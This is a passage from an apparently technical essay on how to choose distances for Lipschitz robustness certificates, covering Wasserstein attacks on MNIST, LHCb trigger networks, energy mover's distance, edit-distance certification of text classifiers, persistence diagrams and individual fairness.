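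Moving the thin white stroke sideways by one pixel now costs 1 and moving it by ten pixels costs 10, whereas both moves have an ℓ2 distance of 6.3. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, measured both distances for common changes to MNIST digits:

| Change | Average ℓ2 | Average Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 5% of the image width | 5.2 | 1.0 |
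| Shift by 10% | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| Shift by 20% | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Rotation by 5° | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Rotation by 10° | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Rotation by 20° | 7.8 | 1.5 |

When the shift is four times larger, the Wasserstein distance is also about four times larger, while the ℓ2 distance only doubles. For shifts, a given Wasserstein distance therefore comes much closer than a given ℓ2 distance to representing the same amount of change everywhere.

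It does badly on other changes. Suppose the stroke is in the middle of an MNIST-sized image and the black background becomes 10% grey. About four fifths of the ink is now in the background, and the distance from the original image is more than 5, so the faint tint counts as a larger change than moving the stroke by five pixels.

A small Wasserstein distance can also change a digit's meaning. Suppose a 4 consists of 100 white pixels, and moving five of them by three pixels each closes its top and makes it a 9. The Wasserstein distance between the two images is 5% × 3 = 0.15, while shifting the whole digit by one pixel gives a distance of 1. In ℓ2, closing the top gives a distance of √10, about 3.2, compared with an average of 5.2 for the smallest shift in the table. Relative to a small shift, the 9 is therefore even closer to the 4 in Wasserstein distance than in ℓ2.

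Rescaling the ink also causes a problem. Dimming an image doesn't change its rescaled version, so the Wasserstein distance between the original and the dimmed image is zero. When Hu, Salman and colleagues divided every pixel value by 30, a network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the MNIST test images. Hu, Salman and colleagues therefore allow only changes that preserve the total amount of ink, so a guarantee of this kind doesn't cover any change in overall brightness.

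The early results also made networks look safer than they were. On MNIST, at a radius of about 0.26, the network from Wong and colleagues kept 91% accuracy under their own attack but only 8% under a stronger one from Hu, Salman and colleagues. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) attributes the original attack's weakness to an approximation that used much less than the permitted distance.

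Training against the stronger attack did little to improve accuracy on shifted and rotated images, which had motivated the distance. When Hu, Salman and colleagues shifted MNIST digits by 20%, their network had 49.3% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for an ordinary network. On digits rotated by 20°, its accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 91.9% for the ordinary network. One likely reason is that the network was robust only at small radii. Its accuracy under attack was 14% at a radius of about 1, which is roughly the distance between an image and a copy shifted by one pixel.

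Certificates are even harder to obtain, because many verification methods begin with the range of values each pixel can take. Wong and colleagues point out that even a small Wasserstein radius allows all the ink at any one pixel to move to its neighbours, or their ink to move into it, so every pixel's range becomes too wide to be useful. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) avoids this problem by adding random noise to the flow of ink between pixels, and presents its method as the first certified defence designed for this distance. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) reports only limited success with the method on time series.

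A Lipschitz bound does not depend on pixel values staying within a range, so an ℓ2 certificate based on one can be converted into a Wasserstein certificate. Moving an amount m of ink from one pixel to another changes the image by √2·m in ℓ2, and the ink travels at least one pixel. If an image contains M white pixels' worth of ink, any image within Wasserstein distance w of it is therefore within √2·M·w in ℓ2. For M = 100, an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 guarantees a Wasserstein radius of 1.58/141, or about 0.011. This covers moving one white pixel by one position, but covering a one-pixel shift of the whole digit would take a radius about ninety times larger.

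### Guarantees in degrees and pixels of shift

If we care about rotations and shifts, we can state the guarantee in degrees of rotation and pixels of shift. A rotation of five degrees then counts as the same amount of change for a thin stroke as for a thick one. For shifts by whole pixels, we don't need a Lipschitz constant. Allowing up to three pixels in each direction gives 7 × 7 = 49 versions of a digit, so we can run the network on all of them and check whether its prediction changes.

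Angles are continuous, so testing a list of them can't rule out a failure in between. An ordinary ℓ2 certificate can cover these gaps, just as Wu and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps in a grid. In the table above, a rotation by 5° moves an MNIST digit by 3.7 on average, or about 0.74 per degree. If the network is right at some angle with a certified radius of 1.58, the certificate covers roughly two degrees on either side. About fifteen such angles would cover everything from −30° to 30°. A proof would need a bound on how fast that particular digit moves, not an average, and would probably need more angles.

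This combination turns a small pixel radius into a guarantee about a large, recognisable change. It also covers some pixel noise on top of the rotation, because the certified balls extend beyond the rotated images. Someone must still choose the largest permitted angle, since rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9. But the angle measures the digit's total rotation, which tangent distance does not do over many small steps.

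The main weakness is that the guarantee covers only the changes on the list. A digit with a slightly longer tail isn't a rotation or a shift of the original, so only the small pixel radius applies to it. Shifting a stored photograph also doesn't reproduce a real camera movement.

### Choosing a distance

A replacement for ℓ2 should follow human judgement, let us compute a bound, and not depend on the classifier it is meant to check.

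| Distance | Follows human judgement | Allows a bound | Independent of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Poorly, except for tiny changes | Yes | Yes |
| LPIPS, DreamSim | Well, until somebody attacks them | Yes, for classifiers built on their features | No, for those classifiers |
| LipSim | Fairly well | Yes, including in ℓ2 | No, if the classifier uses its features |
| Moved ink | Well for shifts, badly for tints and new strokes | Only at small radii | Yes |
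| Degrees and pixels of shift | Well, within chosen limits | Yes, with several tests per image | Yes |

The learned distances match human judgments best, but they rely on trained networks to do so. This is hard to avoid in general, because Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance that agreed perfectly with human labels would already give a perfect classifier. Matching human judgments of visual similarity is a weaker requirement and may not need a trained network. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) proposes a distance that uses no deep features, and questions whether they are needed to match human preferences. It also notes that features from better classifiers can make worse perceptual distances.

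A small ℓ2 radius around each of many rotated and shifted copies of an image is probably the most defensible choice for certificates at present. It covers far fewer changes than a good perceptual distance would, but people can check each part of the claim without trusting another network. Learned distances seem more useful for finding pairs of images for people to label, where a classifier and a person might disagree.

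## Data whose distances have an agreed meaning

Distances computed from pixels are hard to interpret because a reader can tell little about what an image shows from a single pixel value. Many other inputs are measurements with units, such as a momentum or an angle, and people who know the instrument can say how large an error to expect. Multiplying that error by the network's Lipschitz constant gives an upper bound on the resulting change in the output.

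Particle physics offers the most developed example. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which collides protons, the LHCb experiment studies particles that contain a beauty quark. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, by Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, reports that about 4 terabytes of data arrive each second and the experiment can store only 10 gigabytes of it. Software called the trigger decides what to keep, and nobody can recover what it discards. The trigger's networks learn from simulated collisions, which never match the real detector exactly, so their scores should not depend strongly on small errors in calibration or simulation.

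### A limit for each measurement

The design that LHCb uses comes from Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*. Their network g takes a list of measured features and returns one score. They measure input distance in ℓ1 and choose a bound λ such that

|g(x) − g(x')| ≤ λ · (|x₁ − x₁'| + |x₂ − x₂'| + …).

If only one feature changes, only its term remains, so the slope in each feature is at most λ. If λ is 0.1, a measurement error of 0.5 in one rescaled feature changes the score by at most 0.05, and an additional error of 0.3 in a second feature raises that limit to 0.08. A collision that scores 0.2 above the threshold for storage stays above it as long as the errors add up to less than 2.

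Because L depends on units, rescaling gives each feature its own limit. Dividing a momentum by 5 before it enters the network lowers the limit to λ/5 per original unit. According to Williams (2023), in *Robust & Monotonic Neural Networks for Particle Physics & Beyond*, LHCb's experts set these scales before training, based on their knowledge of which differences could carry information. One feature has a natural scale because it is the distance between two points divided by the accuracy with which the detector locates them.

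Kitouni and colleagues also wanted increases in some features never to lower a collision's score. Particles with a beauty quark typically fly about a centimetre before they decay, so a decay far from the collision point is evidence of one. But at very large distances, most of the simulated examples are background, such as particles produced when other particles hit the detector. An ordinary network learns to reject everything at those distances, including any undiscovered long-lived particle that might appear there.

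To prevent this, they add a simple term to the network:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the chosen features).

The slope of g in each feature lies between −λ and λ, so the slope of f in a chosen feature lies between 0 and 2λ. Raising that feature while holding the others fixed never lowers the score. Guaranteeing this loosens the bound, as Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) note in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*. In the example above, an error of 0.5 in a chosen feature can move the final score by 0.10 instead of 0.05.

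The construction needs ℓ1 distance. If λ is 1 and there are two chosen features, g must have a slope of −1 in both for f to be flat in both. An ℓ2 bound rules this out because it limits the sum of the squared slopes to 1. With equal slopes, g could reach only −0.71 in each feature, so f would still rise at 0.29 in each, even where a constant score would fit the data best. The network must also be able to reach its slope limit, so Kitouni and colleagues use GroupSort instead of ReLU.

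### Results from the LHCb trigger

In a simplified version of the problem with two features, the unconstrained network separated signal from background slightly better, scoring 0.94 against 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But it found a smaller share of the particles as their lifetimes grew. The monotonic network found a nearly constant share of those that lived longer than a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), though it lost a few percent of the particles overall. Decision trees with the same requirement did about as well, but their scores jumped in steps, which makes later corrections to the data harder.

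LHCb adopted the design for the data-taking period that began in 2022. The version for the first stage of the trigger had only four inputs and three layers, and ran four times faster than the decision trees it replaced. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) confirms that the networks in the second stage also outperform the earlier trees.

The monotonic guarantee was narrower than the physicists' goal. Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026), in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*, found that the second-stage networks still missed more particles at long lifetimes. The average number of visible collisions per crossing of the proton beams had risen from 1.1 to 5.3. Software sometimes combines tracks from two different collisions into one apparent decay with a very long lifetime, and a network can learn from these false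 decays to give long-lived candidates lower scores. The network receives only features related to the lifetime, not the lifetime itself. Monotonicity holds for one feature at a time with the rest fixed, but a real long-lived particle differs in many features at once.

For one simulated decay, the share of particles that the three-track network kept fell by about 2.2 percentage points per picosecond beyond a lifetime of 4 picoseconds. Albrecht and colleagues reduced this decline to roughly 0.7 points by penalizing unwanted dependence on lifetime during training. The Lipschitz bound could not have solved the problem, because assigning a track to the wrong collision can change the features by far more than a measurement error does.

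Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026) tested the bound most directly, in *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*. They built small networks that recognise muons and electrons and compared them with otherwise identical networks whose bounds were too loose to matter. They then distorted the simulated detector and recomputed the inputs.

| Simulated detector | Constrained network | Unconstrained network |
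|---|---|---|
| Two muon stations displaced by 20 mm in opposite directions | 83% of muons found | 75% |
| Electron showers 30% wider | 81% of electrons found | 76% |

Without distortion the two kinds of network performed identically, and small distortions hardly affected either. Displacements of 20 mm are well beyond what the experiment expects, so the measured benefit matters only in unusual conditions. It came with no visible loss of performance. A tighter bound would have made the networks more robust but less accurate under normal conditions, so Casais Vidal and colleagues kept the bound they had. The networks now run in the trigger, although the published comparison uses only simulated data.

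### The work of rearranging a collision

The trigger compares collisions through a handful of features. Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler (2019), in *The Metric Space of Collider Events*, define a distance between whole collisions instead. They describe a collision by the energies and directions of the particles that come out. The energy mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one collision into another:

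EMD = smallest possible sum of (energy moved × angle moved / R) + |difference in total energy|.

This is the moved-ink distance for images with energy in place of ink, plus a term for collisions with different total energies. R sets the relative weight of the two terms. With R = 1, turning a single particle of 100 GeV (a unit of energy) by an angle of 0.1 gives a distance of 10 GeV, and so does reducing its energy to 90 GeV. With R = 2, the turn gives 5 GeV and the energy loss still gives 10. Physicists can choose any R that is at least half the largest possible angle between particles; below that, the result is not a true distance.

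The distance is unaffected by differences that physicists want to ignore. If one particle splits into two that fly in the same direction and share its energy, the distance between the events with and without the split is zero. Komiske and colleagues argue that pixel comparisons are unstable, because a tiny change in direction can move a particle's full energy into the next detector cell.

A Lipschitz constant has a direct physical meaning here. Physicists often describe a jet, a narrow spray of particles, by adding up each particle's energy times its angle from the jet's axis. This angle is a 1-Lipschitz function of direction, and Komiske and colleagues use Wasserstein duality to show that the sum can differ between two jets by at most R times the distance between them. With R = 1, two jets 10 GeV apart differ by at most 10 GeV in this sum. They compared 30,000 simulated jets before and after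 quarks and gluons turn into the particles that detectors see. The bound held, and some jets nearly reached it at distances below about 10 GeV.

The distance also works well for nearest-neighbour classification. To classify a jet, Komiske and colleagues found the 32 closest of 100,000 labelled jets and counted how many came from a W boson. This method performed nearly as well as neural networks designed for the task. In *The Hidden Geometry of Particle Collisions* (2020), the same three physicists show that several established quantities in collider physics are distances from a collision to the nearest member of some set of idealised collisions.

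Finding such a nearest member requires adjusting a shape and recomputing the distance at every step. NEEMo, from *Finding NEEMo* (Kitouni, Nolte and Williams, 2022), does this with a 1-Lipschitz network. The network works like the critic in a Wasserstein GAN, but it takes a direction as input, and each output is weighted by the energy in that direction. When the collision and the shape have the same total energy, the largest possible difference between their summed weighted outputs equals the energy mover's distance. The slope of the network shows which way to move the shape.

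In Kitouni and colleagues' tests of NEEMo, three circles moved into place over three rings of artificial particles. They also generated jets with three, four or five clusters, and the distance was clearly lowest when the number of fitted centres matched the true number of clusters. The method is exact, as they claim, only if training finds the best function. Training often failed to do this for the critics in Wasserstein GANs, but NEEMo has an easier task because its network has two inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The tests used only synthetic data, and the method is currently too slow to run while the experiment takes data.

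### Counting edits to a text

The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is a familiar measure of how much two texts differ. It is the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that it satisfies all the conditions for a distance. It also avoids the problem of the shifted stroke. Adding a letter at the start of a sentence moves every later letter by one position, so comparing the texts position by position would show changes almost everywhere, but the edit distance is 1.

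*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant of a text classifier with respect to Levenshtein distance. The classifier first turns each character into a vector. Replacing a character changes its vector by at most the largest distance between any two characters' vectors, and inserting or deleting a character adds or removes a vector whose length is at most that of the longest character vector. The larger of these two maximums is the Lipschitz constant of this first step. The later layers work on sequences of vectors, so the paper compares those sequences using an extension of Levenshtein distance, in which deleting a vector adds its length to the total and replacing a vector adds the distance between the old one and the new one.

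Multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound G on how much the lead of one class over another can change per edit. The certified radius is the lead divided by G, rounded down, so a lead of 2.5 with G = 1 certifies two edits. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, 38.80% of the test articles were classified correctly and certified against any single edit, and 13.93% against any two. The method needs one run of the network and was at least 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. *CERT-ED* (2024) uses the same distance to certify classifiers built by randomized smoothing.

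A guarantee against two edits is easy to understand, unlike an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. But one edit can reverse a sentence's meaning. Replacing one letter turns "The sequel is now worth watching" into "The sequel is not worth watching", while replacing "start" with "begin" takes five edits and changes almost nothing. This hardly matters for sorting news by topic, because a single letter seldom changes what an article is about. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested film reviews, where the task is to tell praise from criticism. On a short review, a certificate for one edit can force the wrong answer, just as a pixel certificate can when a 4 becomes a 9.

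### Holes in a shape

Shapes made of scattered points can be compared by their holes instead of the positions of their points. As a disc grows around every point, the discs merge and enclose holes, which later fill in. A persistence diagram records the disc size at which each hole appears and the size at which it vanishes. The distance between two diagrams is found by pairing up their holes and taking the largest difference within any pair, though short-lived holes may be left unpaired for a small penalty. Moving the points slightly changes the diagram only slightly, by a known Lipschitz bound.

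In *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025), Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues feed such diagrams into a network with a known Lipschitz constant K, which gives a certified radius of margin/(2K) in the distance between diagrams. On a standard set of artificial point patterns, the network reached 79.6% accuracy, and its predictions were both correct and certified at a radius of 0.1 for 74.6% of the test patterns. An ordinary network for diagrams reached 84.4% accuracy, but an attack within the same radius reduced this to at most 24.8%.

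Diagrams discard a lot of information, and whether that is acceptable depends on the task. Rotating a shape leaves the distances between its points unchanged, so its diagram stays the same. This is useful for molecules or cells, but it is a problem when the task is to tell a 6 from a 9.

### Similar people, similar chances

Nolte and colleagues also applied the LHCb design to records about people, for tasks such as predicting which borrowers would default and which defendants would reoffend. The design matched or beat earlier monotonic networks with far fewer parameters. However, these records have no detector resolution to set the scales. No measurement can determine how many previous convictions should count as much as a ten-year difference in age.

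Dwork, Hardt and colleagues faced this question in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), where they proposed that a fair procedure treats similar individuals similarly. Suppose a procedure M assigns each person a probability for every possible outcome. Their condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all people x and y,

where d is the distance between two people for the task at hand and D is the distance between their outcome probabilities. This is a Lipschitz condition with L = 1 that names both distances. If the only outcomes are yes and no, D can be the difference in the chance of a yes. Two loan applicants at distance 0.05 must then have chances within five percentage points of each other.

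The condition applies to probabilities because a fixed cutoff would always accept one applicant and always reject another who is almost identical. If D is the difference between two probabilities, 1% and 2% are as close as 50% and 51%, even though one person in the first pair is twice as likely to succeed as the other. Dwork and colleagues therefore also consider a D based on ratios, which puts the first pair much further apart.

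Giving everyone the same chance of a yes satisfies the condition, so they look for the most useful procedure that satisfies it. They also connect the condition to fairness between groups. By the same duality that links critics to Wasserstein distances, the average chance of a yes can differ between two groups by at most the Wasserstein-1 distance between them, with d as the ground distance. Much of the argument about fairness therefore becomes an argument about which d to choose. If one group is poorer, for example, the condition permits a gap when d gives weight to income but may permit none when d ignores it.

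The standard objection is that nobody agrees on d. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged this, and suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose a distance and keep it open to public debate. Later researchers tried to obtain the distance from people or data. Ilvento, in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019), proposed asking a trusted judge mainly which of two people is more similar to a third, because that is easier than giving a number. Jung, Kearns and colleagues, in *Eliciting and Enforcing Subjective Individual Fairness* (2019), avoided needing a full distance by asking which pairs of people deserve equal treatment and training a classifier to respect the answers. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) learned distances from data, for example by giving no weight to differences that mostly reflect a protected characteristic such as race.

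These methods make the condition usable, but they can't resolve a disagreement about what is fair, because somebody still has to choose the judges or decide which characteristics to protect. A certificate can prove that a procedure satisfies the condition under the chosen distance, which is valuable for an audit, but people who reject the distance have no reason to accept the result as fair.

### Who sets the scale

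In all these fields, people based the distance on knowledge of the task, not on the network under test. That makes L easier to interpret, but they still had to make choices about scale that their knowledge did not settle.

Even within LHCb, researchers have chosen input scales and λ differently. Delaney and colleagues entered momenta in GeV, so an error of 1 GeV counts the same at any momentum, but they took logarithms of several other features, so an error of 10% counts the same at any size. They chose λ partly to fit the detector's resolution. Casais Vidal and colleagues took logarithms of most inputs, then rescaled each one so that most of the training data lay between 0 and 1. They chose the smallest λ that did not harm classification, so it reflects the spread of the data and the difficulty of the task more than the accuracy of the instrument.

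The energy mover's distance is also not the only reasonable one for collisions. Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Metric on the Space of Collider Events?*, write that the best choice depends on the criteria. They prefer a related distance that is faster to compute and has an adjustable length, which sets how much moving energy counts relative to creating or destroying it. When they tuned that length for recognising W bosons among jets with a wide range of momenta, their distance outperformed the energy mover's distance. Edit distance involves a similar choice, since it counts every edit equally, whether the edit corrects a typing error or turns "now" into "not".
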